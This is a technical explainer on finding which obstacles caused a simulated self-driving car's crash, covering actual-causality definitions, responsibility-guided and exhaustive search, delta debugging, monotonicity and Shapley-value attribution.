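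The model must include obstacles that the car did not detect during the failed run. Removing something the car did detect may put it on a new path, where it detects one of these obstacles and swerves away from the original crash. The obstacle can therefore stop a candidate set from reproducing the crash, even though it cannot be part of the explanation.

The two search algorithms in the same paper treat unseen obstacles differently. As written, the exhaustive one switches only the observed obstacles on and off, so the unseen ones stay on the track. The faster one removes everything outside the candidate set, as the definition of a sufficient explanation requires. The two could produce different explanations for the same crash, so an investigator should state which rule the analysis followed.

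### What counts as the same crash

The four-obstacle scene shows that a pass/fail outcome is too coarse, because a different crash would count as a repeat of the original. The exact trajectory is too fine, because removing almost any obstacle shifts the car's path slightly. An explanation would still exist, since keeping every obstacle repeats the run exactly, although Elimelech and colleagues conclude that none would. That explanation would probably list almost everything the car saw.

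Yaacov and colleagues sort failed runs into types, which the investigator defines. For the car, they assign 1 to a successful run and −i to a crash on or near obstacle i. A run in which the car parks short of the end zone involves no crash, so it would need its own number.

The boundaries between crash types are arbitrary. Two cones may stand so close together that it hardly matters which one the car hits. If each cone has its own crash type, the model would still count hitting one instead of the other as avoiding a crash. An investigator could merge the two types, but should do so before running the interventions, because afterward it is too easy to choose the types that give a convenient answer.

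Failure types also help with preemption, which a two-layer model cannot represent by itself. Suppose a car hits obstacle A, but would have hit obstacle B further along if A had not been there.

| Obstacles present | Result | O if any crash counts | O if only a crash into A counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Hits A | 1 | 1 |
| A only | Hits A | 1 | 1 |
| B only | Hits B | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | Finishes | 0 | 0 |

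If any crash counts as the failure, O = A ∨ B. This is the same equation as for the two matches in the dry forest, and it makes A and B look equally responsible, although the car never reached B. If only a crash into A counts, O = A, and A alone is the cause. The failure type records which of the two possible crashes happened, as the hit variables did in the rock-throwing example.

This works only when the backup would have led to a different type of crash. In the earlier LiteRacer scene, obstacles 1 and 3 can both lead to the same type of crash, into obstacle 6. Recording the side from which the car reached obstacle 6 might distinguish the two cases, but each such refinement makes the recorded outcome closer to the exact trajectory.

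### Adding the steps in between

Halpern uses an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn to show why adding and removing inputs cannot always reveal which one contributed to the outcome. A bulb can draw power from battery A or battery B, and a switch selects between them. Both batteries are charged and the switch is set to B, so B lights the bulb and A contributes nothing. Yet in a model with variables only for the batteries, the switch and the bulb, A counts as part of a cause, because the bulb would depend on A if the switch were set to A. Halpern also describes a second mechanism that gives the same output as the first for every combination of inputs, but in which A does contribute. The two mechanisms differ only in what happens when someone interferes with the steps between input and output, so telling them apart requires variables for those steps.

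The same approach could separate obstacles 1 and 3. Suppose that obstacle 1 made the car swerve towards obstacle 6, and that obstacle 3 would have done so only if the car had not already swerved. Writing S₁ and S₃ for the two swerves, the model is

S₁ = v₁, S₃ = v₃ ∧ ¬S₁, O = v₅ ∧ v₆ ∧ (S₁ ∨ S₃).

In the original run, the car swerved at obstacle 1 (S₁ = 1) but not at obstacle 3 (S₃ = 0). Halpern's definition lets the investigator hold S₃ at 0 while removing obstacle 1. In the simulator, this means removing obstacle 1 and overriding the steering so that the car does not swerve at obstacle 3. The car then does not crash, so obstacle 1 is a cause by itself, and obstacle 3 is not part of any cause.

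Halpern notes that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it. An investigator with a black-box controller can override the steering, but can't set a variable such as "the network detected obstacle 3" without access to the network's internals.

Deeper models also grow very quickly. The 2024 runs averaged about 64 decisions each. With one variable per decision for the observation, one for the command and one for the car's state, the model would have 192 variables between the switches and the outcome, and each observation is an image of 5,000 pixels. Elimelech and colleagues settled for two layers because explanations from deeper models require much more computation.

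That choice would be harder to defend for some other machines. *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (2017) argues that a theory of causes should cover timing, and gives the example of an infusion, where duration matters as much as rate. Researchers have begun to build such models. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024), for example, converts a causal model into a system whose variables change step by step.

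### Causes that are patterns over time

Sometimes the cause is a pattern of events rather than a single event. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues study such causes in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024), building on a definition by Coenen and colleagues. Roughly, a pattern of inputs caused an effect if both occurred in the run, the effect is missing from the most similar runs that lack the pattern, and no narrower pattern meets these two conditions.

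In their example, a machine has inputs x and y and an output e. During the run, x is on at every step, y is never on, and e occurs. Three candidate causes show how the definition works:

- **"x was on at every step"** is too narrow. In the most similar run without this pattern, x is off only at the first step, and e still occurs.
- **"y was on at the start, or x was on at some step"** is too broad, because the second half passes the test without the first.
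- **"x was on at some step"** is the cause. Without it, x is never on, and in the most similar such run e never occurs.

For a car, such an answer might be "the lidar detected obstacle 3 at some point before the bend", which a list of obstacles cannot express. Finkbeiner and colleagues developed the first algorithm that finds such causes for a broad class of effects. Earlier algorithms could only check a proposed cause or search within a narrow class.

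These methods do not yet suit a car steered by a neural network. They need a finite-state model of the system, with signals that are either on or off. They also assume the analyst can change each input without affecting the others, as *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) explains. Lidar images break this assumption because each one depends on earlier steering. Treating the scene as the input would restore independence, but a static scene has no pattern over time. The definition in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) also requires every run with the same inputs to show the effect, so a crash that happens on only some repeats would have no cause under it.

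### Learning a model from simulated trials

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, learn one causal model from many trials and use it to explain individual failures. For their first task, they simulated 20,000 attempts by a robot to stack one cube on another, with random horizontal offsets, drop heights and cube colours, and recorded whether the upper cube stayed on. Because the settings were random, no hidden factor could have influenced both the settings and the result. From these data, an algorithm learned a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables influence others, with a probability table for each. The offsets and the drop height affected success, but the colours did not.

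To explain a failed attempt, the method searches for the fewest changes that would raise the predicted chance of success above 80%. One cube, dropped from a height of 5 cm and 1.5 cm off centre, had a predicted chance of 58%. A lower drop raised this to 91%, so the explanation was that the robot had dropped the cube from too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have worked. The order in which the program tries the variables determines which of the two correct explanations it gives.

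The approach can treat as variables some conditions that the obstacle model has to hold fixed. In the second task, dropping a ball into a container, the container's type, height and width are all variables, and an engineer could treat fog density the same way. However, even after 800,000 simulated drops, the algorithm could not determine the direction of four links it had found between the container's properties, so the researchers set those directions by hand.

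On real robots, the model scored 71% and 69% for stacking and 72% for the ball. These scores measure how closely the predicted chances of success matched the observed ones, not how many explanations were right. For stacking, the predictions were least accurate at greater drop heights, where real cubes fell off more often than the model predicted.

An explanation from this model also rests on a prediction rather than a rerun of the failed attempt. The model predicted a 58% chance that the off-centre cube would stay on, so the attempt may have failed because of some small variation that the model leaves out.

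The number of combinations is a bigger problem for driving. The stacking model divides each of the two offsets into five intervals and the drop height into seven, which makes 175 combinations, with about 114 simulated attempts for each. A driving scene with fifteen obstacles, each with two coordinates divided into five intervals, would have 5³⁰ combinations, or nearly 10²¹. For one crash in a repeatable simulator, rerunning the scene is more direct and takes less computation. A learned model makes more sense when the possible causes are a few global conditions or when the investigator cannot repeat the failure.

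### Whether emptied scenes mislead the network

Removing objects may create a scene unlike any in the network's training data. If the network behaves oddly on a nearly empty track only because such tracks were rare in training, the result does little to explain the original crash.

The problem is probably milder for obstacles than for pixels, because removing a cone leaves ordinary road, whereas blacking out parts of a photograph produces an image that no camera would take. The available details of LiteRacer's training are also mildly reassuring. Elimelech and colleagues trained their 2024 controller on random variations of their three-obstacle test environment. If the default controller in the 2026 study was trained the same way, scenes with two or three obstacles would resemble its training scenes more closely than the original crash scenes, which had 6 to 15. Crowding itself might then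 have caused some of those crashes, and the causal model has no variable for it.

City streets may pose the opposite risk, since a network trained among parked cars could respond strangely to an empty kerb. An investigator can test for this by moving the suspect object to a harmless spot instead of deleting it, which keeps the number of objects the same. Yaacov and colleagues introduced continuous positions, which make this possible within the causal model. If the crash stops whether the object is moved or deleted, the emptiness of the scene is unlikely to be the reason. If it stops only when the object is deleted, the investigator should try several other spots before calling the object a cause.

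## Searching for the conditions that reproduce a failure

Testing whether a set of obstacles reproduces a crash takes one run, but the number of sets doubles with each extra obstacle. In driving tests by Yaacov and colleagues, 400 simulation runs took roughly 7 to 27 minutes. At that speed, testing all 32,768 sets in a 15-obstacle scene would take about ten hours to a day and a half, and a 20-obstacle scene would take 32 times as long.

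Checking a proposed explanation can also take many runs. A sufficient explanation must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of its obstacles reproduces the crash, and a set of k obstacles has 2ᵏ − 2 nonempty smaller subsets. If the scene is monotone, any subset that reproduces the crash still reproduces it when obstacles are added back, so the investigator needs only k runs, each leaving out one obstacle. Without monotonicity, the smaller subsets have to be tested too.

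### Exhaustive search

The simplest procedure in the June 2026 study by Elimelech and colleagues tests every subset of the obstacles that the car observed and keeps the smallest one that reproduces the original type of crash. This subset is the smallest sufficient explanation among the observed obstacles.

The number of runs an exhaustive search needs depends on how many obstacles the car observed, not how many were on the track. In the study's eight crashes with 15 obstacles on the track, exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs, far fewer than the 32,768 needed to test every combination of 15 obstacles. With eight crashes, the median is the average of the two middle values, which must be 256 (2^8) and 2,048 (2^11), so the car had observed 8 obstacles in one of those scenes and 11 in the other.

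This procedure wastes runs because it continues after finding the answer. An investigator who tries the smallest subsets first can stop at the first one that reproduces the crash. If there are 10 observed obstacles and the smallest explanation contains three of them, this takes at most 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 runs instead of 1,024. Yaacov and colleagues use this stopping rule in their later search for necessary explanations, but Elimelech and colleagues did not use it in the baseline for their method.

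### Responsibility-guided search

That method first estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility, then tries the highest-scoring obstacles first:

1. Create m random variations of the crash scene, each with some of the observed obstacles removed, and run them all.
2. Keep the removals that stopped the original type of crash.
3. Discard any removal that contains a smaller one on the list.
4. Give every obstacle in a remaining removal of size s a score of 1/s. If an obstacle appears in several, use its highest score. If it appears in none, its score is 0.
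5. Starting from an empty track, add obstacles in order of score and run the car after each addition, until the original crash returns.
6. Optionally, minimise the result by running every subset of the obstacles now on the track and keeping the smallest that reproduces the crash.

In the idealised LiteRacer scene, accurate scores would rank obstacles 5 and 6 first, followed by 1 and 3, tied at 1/2. The crash would recur once the scene included a third obstacle, giving {1, 5, 6} or {3, 5, 6} depending on how the program breaks the tie.

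Yaacov and colleagues choose which obstacles to keep by measuring what happens when obstacles are removed. They do this because crashes are rare among the sampled scenes, which therefore include many removals that stop the crash but few small sets of obstacles that reproduce it.

If the crash returns once k obstacles are on the track, the whole search takes about

m + k + 2ᵏ

runs: m for sampling, k for adding obstacles and 2ᵏ for minimising. A bad ranking is expensive because it increases k, which is in the exponent.

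### What guidance saved on 32 crashes

Elimelech and colleagues compared the two procedures on 32 LiteRacer crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians.

| Obstacles in the scene | Size of smallest explanation | Exhaustive search, runs | Guided, not minimised (100 samples), runs and set size | Guided and minimised (100 samples), runs | Guided and minimised (200 samples), runs | Guided and minimised (300 samples), runs |
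|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 105 runs, 5 obstacles | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 105 runs, 5.5 obstacles | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 109 runs, 9 obstacles | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 109 runs, 9.5 obstacles | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

With minimisation, the guided search found an explanation for every crash that was as small as the one found by exhaustive search. This was not guaranteed, because the guided search looks for smaller explanations only within the set of obstacles it has already built, and a smaller explanation could include an obstacle outside that set.

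With 6 obstacles, guidance didn't help. Only 64 different scenes exist, so drawing 100 samples takes more runs than trying every scene, and many of the samples must have been duplicates. With 9 obstacles, guidance saved at most 15 runs, and with 200 or 300 samples it took many more runs than exhaustive search.

Sampling reduced the number of runs most clearly with 12 obstacles, where 200 samples cut the total from 1,024 to 335. The second hundred samples lowered the typical value of k from 9 to 7, which reduced the runs needed for minimising from 512 to 128. A third hundred added runs without lowering k further. With 15 obstacles and only 100 samples, the guided search needed 1,261 runs, more than the 1,152 for exhaustive search. The ranking was so poor that the program had to put most of the observed obstacles back before the crash returned.

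Skipping minimisation keeps the search to just over 100 runs, but the resulting sets are two to three times too large. They reproduce the crash but are not sufficient explanations, because they include unnecessary obstacles. An engineer who only wants to remove some obstacles from a scene before debugging might accept the larger sets.

King's College London's news release about the study, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), describes the saving as "orders of magnitude". The largest saving in the published medians is about one order of magnitude, from 1,152 runs to 109, and it comes from skipping minimisation. For minimal explanations, the best saving is about threefold and depends on comparison with a baseline that never stops early. In a scene with 10 observed obstacles and an explanation containing three of them, trying small sets first takes at most 176 runs, about half the 335 that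 guided search needed.

Guiding the search should matter more in larger scenes. If there are 20 observed obstacles and the smallest explanation involves five of them, a search that stops early could still take 21,700 runs.

### How a bystander gets credit

The scores in the guided search are estimates, and a small sample can give a high score to an obstacle that had nothing to do with the crash. Suppose that in the idealised scene one random variation removes obstacles 2 and 5, and the crash stops because obstacle 5 is gone. If no other sample stops the crash by removing obstacle 5 alone, the program keeps {2, 5} and gives each obstacle a score of 1/2. Obstacle 2 then has the same score as obstacles 1 and 3, although its true responsibility is 0, and obstacle 5 gets half the score it should.

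A sample that removes only obstacle 5 would correct this, since the program would then discard {2, 5}. The chance of drawing such a sample depends on how often the program removes each obstacle. If it removes each of 10 obstacles with probability 1/2, a given sample has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing only obstacle 5, and 100 samples have about a 9% chance of including one that does. If it removes each obstacle with probability 1/10, the chance for 100 samples rises to 98%. But the program would then rarely remove four or five obstacles together, so it would miss causes that involve many substitutes.

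The results with 12 obstacles suggest that such errors were common. If ten obstacles are added in random order, the median number needed to include three particular ones is nine. The guided search with 100 samples also had to add nine obstacles before the crash returned, so its ranking may have been no better than chance. With 200 samples, it had to add seven.

These errors slow the search but don't make its answer wrong. Every candidate set has to reproduce the crash in an actual run, whatever its members' scores. In the worst case the program puts every obstacle back, which recreates the original scene and therefore the crash. Minimisation then tests every subset and removes any obstacles that aren't needed to reproduce the crash. A set that has been through both steps is a valid sufficient explanation even if the scores were random. Neither step corrects the scores, so an investigator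 shouldn't report a sampled score as an obstacle's degree of responsibility.

### Weighting responsibility by distance

Even perfectly accurate scores may not help much, because many obstacles can tie. Yaacov and colleagues describe a LiteRacer car that crashes in a scene whose only sufficient explanation is {7, 8, 9}. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1, and the ranking doesn't place 7, 8 and 9 ahead of 0 and 5.

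In October 2026 they proposed a measure that also takes into account how far an obstacle has to move. It needs a distance d between two versions of a scene, which the investigator chooses. A **distance-weighted actual cause** is a set of obstacles for which some new positions change the outcome, provided that no subset of those obstacles could change it with a smaller move. An obstacle's **distance-weighted responsibility** is

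1 / (1 + d),

where d is the distance from the original scene to the closest such change that involves the obstacle. If there is none, its responsibility is 0. An obstacle that only has to move slightly scores close to 1.

Yaacov and colleagues describe the older measure as a special case in which d counts the obstacles that change. However, this special case reproduces only the older measure's ranking, not its values, since a single decisive obstacle would score 1/2 instead of 1.

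To estimate the new scores, the program shifts randomly chosen obstacles by random amounts and considers the resulting scenes from closest to farthest. When a shift changes the outcome, the program records which obstacles moved and scores them, unless it has already recorded a subset of them. With 200 samples and straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the new scores separated the tied obstacles as follows. The last column gives the distance d calculated from each score.

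| Obstacle | Older responsibility | Distance-weighted responsibility | Closest sampled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

When obstacles are added in this order, the crash returns at the third. Minimising three obstacles takes 8 runs, so the search takes 3 + 8 = 11 runs after sampling. Under the older measure, a program that breaks ties by obstacle number would start with obstacles 0 and 5. If the crash returned only once all five obstacles were on the track, the search would take 5 + 32 = 37 runs.

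The definition does not guarantee that obstacles in a sufficient explanation will score highest. An irrelevant obstacle can also get credit if it happens to move along with one that matters.

Obstacles 0 and 5 also affect whether the car crashes. Removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents the crash, even though obstacles 7, 8 and 9 remain and are enough to cause it when they are alone on the track. Some other obstacle must therefore prevent the crash when obstacle 0 is missing, which is possible only because the scene is not monotone. In a monotone scene, every obstacle with a responsibility above 0 belongs to some sufficient explanation, but here obstacles 0 and 5 have the maximum responsibility and belong to none.

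### Results for 10 to 14 obstacles

Yaacov and colleagues tested the new ranking on 12 types of LiteRacer track and three types of MetaDrive road, with 100 crashes for each. Each scene had 10 to 14 obstacles, and the researchers used only crashes in which the car had observed all of them. An exhaustive search therefore meant trying 1,024 sets in the smallest scenes and 16,384 in the largest.

Both guided searches generally needed fewer runs than exhaustive search, and the gap grew with the number of obstacles. The distance-weighted ranking consistently needed fewer runs than the older ranking, often far fewer, and doubling its sample from 50 to 100 reduced its total runs further in most settings. The exhaustive baseline again ran every subset, so the comparison with it has the same weakness as the June comparison. The comparison between the two rankings does not depend on that baseline, so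 it is more convincing.

A scene can have several sufficient explanations, and an investigator may want them all. To measure how well each ranking helps find them, the researchers computed every explanation of each crash. They then went down the ranking one obstacle at a time and recorded coverage, the fraction of explanations whose obstacles had all appeared so far. Averaging coverage over the whole ranking (the area under the coverage curve) gives a score between 0 and 1.

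The distance-weighted ranking scored higher than the older ranking in 74 of the 75 combinations of track type and obstacle count, and tied with it in the other. In LiteRacer, the distance-weighted ranking scored between 0.19 and 0.46, and the older ranking scored between 0.08 and 0.23. In MetaDrive, the distance-weighted ranking scored between 0.30 and 0.46, and the older ranking scored between 0.15 and 0.41.

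In a scene with 12 obstacles and a single explanation made up of three of them, a perfect ranking would score 0.75 and a random one would average about 0.19. If explanations in these scenes were about this size, the older ranking was often close to random, which agrees with the June results. The distance-weighted ranking was clearly better than random but far from perfect. An investigator who examined only the top few obstacles would still miss many of the explanations.

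### Choosing a distance

Yaacov and colleagues repeated the experiments with the Chamfer distance, which compares two scenes as sets of points. It averages the distance from each obstacle in one scene to the nearest obstacle in the other, then does the same in the opposite direction. Euclidean distance tracks each obstacle individually, so if two identical cones swap places, it counts both moves. The Chamfer distance is zero in that case because the same places are occupied. A distance of zero seems right for identical cones, since the lidar would return the same images, but wrong if one of the objects is a pedestrian.

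The choice between Chamfer and Euclidean distance made little difference in LiteRacer, where the coverage scores never differed by more than 0.06. Some gaps were larger in MetaDrive. On the curved road with 14 obstacles, the Chamfer version scored 0.56 and the Euclidean version 0.44. That gap is hard to interpret because the older ranking, which doesn't use a distance, also has different scores in the two sets of results (0.16 and 0.21).

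The choice of units may matter more than the distance formula. Yaacov and colleagues describe an obstacle's position by two numbers from 0 to 1, one across the track and one along it. If an investigator measured distance directly in these coordinates on a track 1.6 units wide and about 16 long, moving an obstacle 0.16 units sideways would count the same as moving it 1.6 units along the track. The ranking would therefore favour obstacles whose position along the track was critical. Converting the coordinates to physical lengths first avoids this.

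### Delta debugging

Software engineers faced the same search problem long before anyone applied actual causality to cars. A web browser crashes on a page with 896 lines of code, and someone has to find the lines responsible. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this with a method called delta debugging, which reduced that page to a single line. In a crash scene, obstacles take the place of lines:

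1. Split the obstacles into two groups of about equal size.
2. Run the car with each group alone. If one group reproduces the crash, discard everything else and return to step 1 with that group.
3. Otherwise, run the scene with each group left out in turn. If the crash persists without a group, discard that group and return to step 2 with the others.
4. If nothing has worked, split the obstacles into twice as many groups, or into single obstacles if there are too few for that, and return to step 2.
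5. Stop when every group is a single obstacle and leaving out any one of them stops the crash.

The method needs no samples and no ranking. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, works through a case with eight elements in which the failure requires 1, 7 and 8. With obstacles as the elements, it goes like this:

| Obstacles left | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Two groups of four | Neither reproduces the crash |
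| 1 to 8 | Four pairs | No pair reproduces it, but it persists without 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Three pairs | It persists without 5 and 6 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Two pairs, then single obstacles | It persists without 2 |
| 1, 7, 8 | Single obstacles | Leaving out any one stops it |

Zeller counts 19 tests. Two of them repeat earlier ones, so a program that stores every result runs only 17, compared with 256 for exhaustive search.

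The resulting set is **1-minimal**, which means that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. This is weaker than the minimality a sufficient explanation requires, because removing two elements at once might leave a smaller set that still fails. Suppose obstacle A alone causes a crash, adding obstacle B steers the car clear of A, and adding obstacle C as well pushes it back toward A. Removing A from the full set leaves nothing to hit, removing B makes the car swerve the other way and miss A, and removing C lets the car stay clear of A. The set {A, B, C} is therefore 1-minimal, even though A is enough to cause the crash. In a monotone scene this can't happen, so every 1-minimal set is a sufficient explanation.

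Delta debugging gives a weaker guarantee but never needs more than n² + 3n runs for n obstacles, or 2 log₂ n if a single obstacle causes the crash whatever else is on the track. For 11 observed obstacles the upper limit is 154 runs, well below the 399 that guided search typically needed in the 15-obstacle scenes. The investigator can then turn the 1-minimal set into a proper sufficient explanation by testing all its smaller subsets, which takes at most six more runs for a set of three obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues compared their method only with exhaustive search, so their results don't show whether ranking by responsibility is better than delta debugging, a much older approach. For scenes of this size, delta debugging followed by a full check of the subsets looks like the better first choice.

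### When the assumptions of delta debugging fail

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) lists consistency, unambiguity and monotonicity as assumptions behind delta debugging, and driving scenes can violate all three.

Consistency means that every test gives a definite yes or no. Some simulators give different results when they repeat the same scene. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to that case by repeating runs.

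Simplifying a failing case can produce a case that fails for a different reason. Zeller fed 10,000 random characters to a text formatter called troff, which crashed. When any crash counted as the failure, delta debugging reduced the input to 3 characters, but these triggered a different bug. When the program had to crash at the same point in its code, the result was 393 characters. A search through an autonomous system's crash scenes can have the same problem unless it checks the failure type.

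Unambiguity means that if two sets each reproduce the failure, then so do the elements they share. The LiteRacer crash with explanations {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} breaks this rule, because obstacles 5 and 6 are not enough without 1 or 3. Delta debugging still works on such a scene, but it returns only one explanation, which depends on how the program groups the obstacles. Zeller's browser page contained several elements of the kind that caused the crash, and the method returned one of them. He suggests running the method again on the rest of the page. Doing the same with obstacles would miss overlapping explanations, because removing 3, 5 and 6 also removes part of {1, 5, 6}. An investigator could instead remove only obstacle 3 and search again.

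Assuming monotonicity is tempting because it saves many runs. Cleve and Zeller (2000) point out in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* that if a set of elements does not reproduce a monotone failure, the search can skip all its subsets. The number of tests then grows at worst in proportion to the number of elements, provided every test gives a definite result. Tao and Xue use a more cautious version that estimates from past tests how likely the problem is to be monotone, and skips tests with that probability. When used to reduce computer programs, this version cut processing time by 59% compared with one leading tool and 22% compared with another, and the final programs were slightly smaller.

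For crash scenes, the strict shortcut can rule out the correct answer. In the scene with the explanation {7, 8, 9}, the same crash does not happen when only obstacle 0 is removed. A program that assumed monotonicity would therefore rule out every set without obstacle 0, so it would never test {7, 8, 9}, the scene's only sufficient explanation.

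## Separating factors that interact

The obstacles in that scene interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on which others are present. This is why obstacle 0 can matter even though it is not part of the scene's only sufficient explanation. An engineer who studies each obstacle separately will misread such a scene, and the kind of interaction determines the kind of mistake.

### Four ways for two factors to combine

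Suppose a scene may contain two factors, A and B. An engineer can run the scene with neither factor, with each one alone, and with both, then compare the results to see how the factors combine.

| Factors present | Both needed | Either suffices | A masks B | B prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A only | Pass | Crash | Crash into A | Crash |
| B only | Pass | Crash | Crash into B | Pass |
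| A and B | Crash | Crash | Crash into A | Pass |

When both factors are needed, A might make the car swerve into B. When either is enough, one can substitute for the other, as with obstacles 1 and 3 in the earlier LiteRacer crash. The masking case is preemption again, because a car that hits A never reaches B. In the prevention case, A alone causes a crash, but B makes the car take a wider line and miss A.

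Most engineers would start by changing one factor at a time, either removing it from the full scene or adding it to an empty one. These two tests often lead to opposite conclusions.

| Pattern | Removing one factor from the full scene | Adding one factor to an empty scene |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Either removal stops the crash, so each factor looks like the whole cause | No crash, so both look harmless |
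| Either suffices | The crash persists, so both look harmless | Each causes the crash |
| A masks B | Removing A leads to a crash into B; removing B changes nothing | Each causes its own crash |
| B prevents | The full scene passes; removing B causes a crash | A causes a crash; B looks harmless |

Running both tests on a 15-obstacle scene takes 32 runs, but they can still miss an interaction. In the idealised LiteRacer scene, obstacles 1 and 3 look harmless in both tests, so the engineer has to remove obstacles in pairs to detect their effect. Removing each obstacle and each pair in turn from the 15-obstacle scene takes 120 runs, and finding interactions among larger groups takes more.

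Whether a case counts as masking or prevention depends on which failure the engineer is studying. If the engineer is studying the crash into B, then A prevents that crash by causing a different one first. The four-obstacle scene from Elimelech and colleagues is an example.

Preventers are easy to overlook after a crash, because any that would have worked were missing. The engineer has to try adding objects to the scene, such as a barrier on the inside of the bend, because removing objects will never show that the barrier would have kept the car away from A.

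### When an extra obstacle prevents the crash

Consider a scene with three obstacles in which the car crashes with {A}, {A, C} or {A, B, C} on the track and passes with any other set. As in the delta-debugging example, B steers the car clear of A and C sends it back. Here, though, C makes no difference when B is absent. As an equation,

O = A ∧ (C ∨ ¬B).

The only sufficient explanation is {A}, since the other two crashing sets both contain it. To find the necessary explanations, the engineer starts with all three obstacles and removes one at a time:

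- Without A, the car passes.
- Without B, it still crashes.
- Without C, it passes, because B now steers it clear of A.

The necessary explanations are therefore {A} and {C}. The hitting-set rule would have given only {A}, because C is not in any sufficient explanation. Applied to the necessary explanations, the rule would give {A, C} as a sufficient explanation, when A alone is enough. The rule holds only for monotone scenes, and this one is not monotone because adding B to {A} prevents the crash.

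An engineer making repairs might remove C, see the car get through, and then remove B too, because removing B made no difference earlier. With only A left on the track, the car crashes again.

The scene from Yaacov and colleagues with the explanation {7, 8, 9} has the same feature. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 together correspond to A, obstacle 0 corresponds to C, and at least one of the others must act like B.

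An engineer can find such an obstacle by starting from the scene without obstacle 0 and removing the others one by one until only 7, 8 and 9 are left. The crash doesn't happen in the first scene but does in the last, so it must return at some step. The obstacle removed at that step was preventing the crash, at least in combination with the obstacles still on the track.

A quick check also identifies some non-monotone scenes. If removing an obstacle stops the crash, and a known sufficient explanation doesn't include that obstacle, the scene is not monotone. A scene with no such obstacle may still be non-monotone.

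### Dividing the credit

Engineers often want one number for each factor. A popular choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Let v(S) be the outcome when only the factors in S are present. This can be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, or it can be a failure rate. Now add the factors one at a time in some order, and record how much v changes when each one joins. A factor's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For n factors forming the set N,

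φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor i. The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the full scene and the empty one.

With two factors, the formula becomes

φ_A = ½ [ v(A) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(A, B) − v(B) ].

With two factors, the Shapley value of A is the average of the two one-at-a-time tests, which add A to an empty scene and remove it from the full one. The tests give 0 and 1 if failure requires both factors, and 1 and 0 if either is enough. The average is 1/2 in both cases, so the Shapley value cannot distinguish them.

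The pairwise interaction index can. For two factors it is

I_AB = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅),

which compares the effect of adding both with the sum of their separate effects. With more factors, the index averages

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over every set S of the remaining factors, with weight |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!.

| Pattern | Shapley values of A and B | Interaction index | Degrees of responsibility of A and B |
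|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1/2 and 1/2 | +1 | 1 and 1 |
| Either suffices | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| A masks B, counting only crashes into A | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| B prevents | 1/2 and −1/2 | −1 | None, since the full scene passes |

The index is −1 both when either factor alone causes the crash and when B prevents it, so the index also isn't enough by itself. B's Shapley value is negative only in the second case. For a pair of factors, the two Shapley values and the index determine the whole truth table if the result for the empty scene is known.

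In the idealised LiteRacer scene, obstacles 5 and 6 have Shapley values of 5/12 each, and obstacles 1 and 3 have 1/12 each. The interaction index is +2/3 for 5 and 6, because the crash requires both, and −1/3 for 1 and 3, because either can substitute for the other. The Shapley values rank the obstacles in the same order as the degrees of responsibility, but the small values for 1 and 3 could mislead an engineer who can't move 5 or 6 and must therefore remove both 1 and 3.

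In the three-obstacle scene, the Shapley values are 5/6 for A, 1/3 for C and −1/6 for B, while the degrees of responsibility are 1 for A and C and 0 for B. An obstacle with no effect would also have a responsibility of 0, but B's negative Shapley value shows that B tends to prevent the crash.

The main argument against using Shapley values here is that they average over many scenes that never occurred, including nearly empty ones. The resulting scores identify neither a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash nor a change that avoids it. Calculating them exactly also requires a run for every subset of the factors. Sampling 100 random orders of 15 obstacles still takes about 1,400 runs if few are repeats. For one crash in a repeatable simulator, it is probably better to look directly for such a set or change and use the index only for pairs that seem to interact, which takes four runs per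 pair.

### Fog and a low sun

The same calculations work for failure rates, so they can be applied to conditions such as fog and light, which the obstacle model holds fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car fails at the following rates:

| | Sun high | Sun low |
|---|---|---|
| **No fog** | 1% | 4% |
| **Fog** | 3% | 30% |

Running every combination of the chosen levels, as here, is called a factorial comparison. An engineer who changed one condition at a time would find that fog adds 2 percentage points to the 1% baseline failure rate and a low sun adds 3, and would expect a rate of 6% with both. The actual rate is 30%, so the interaction is 30 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 24 points.

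The Shapley value is 14 points for fog and 15 for the low sun. Each condition gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction, or 2 + 12 and 3 + 12. Fog adds only 2 points under a high sun, but someone who saw only the Shapley values might conclude that fog alone makes the car much more dangerous. A report on conditions like these should give all four rates.

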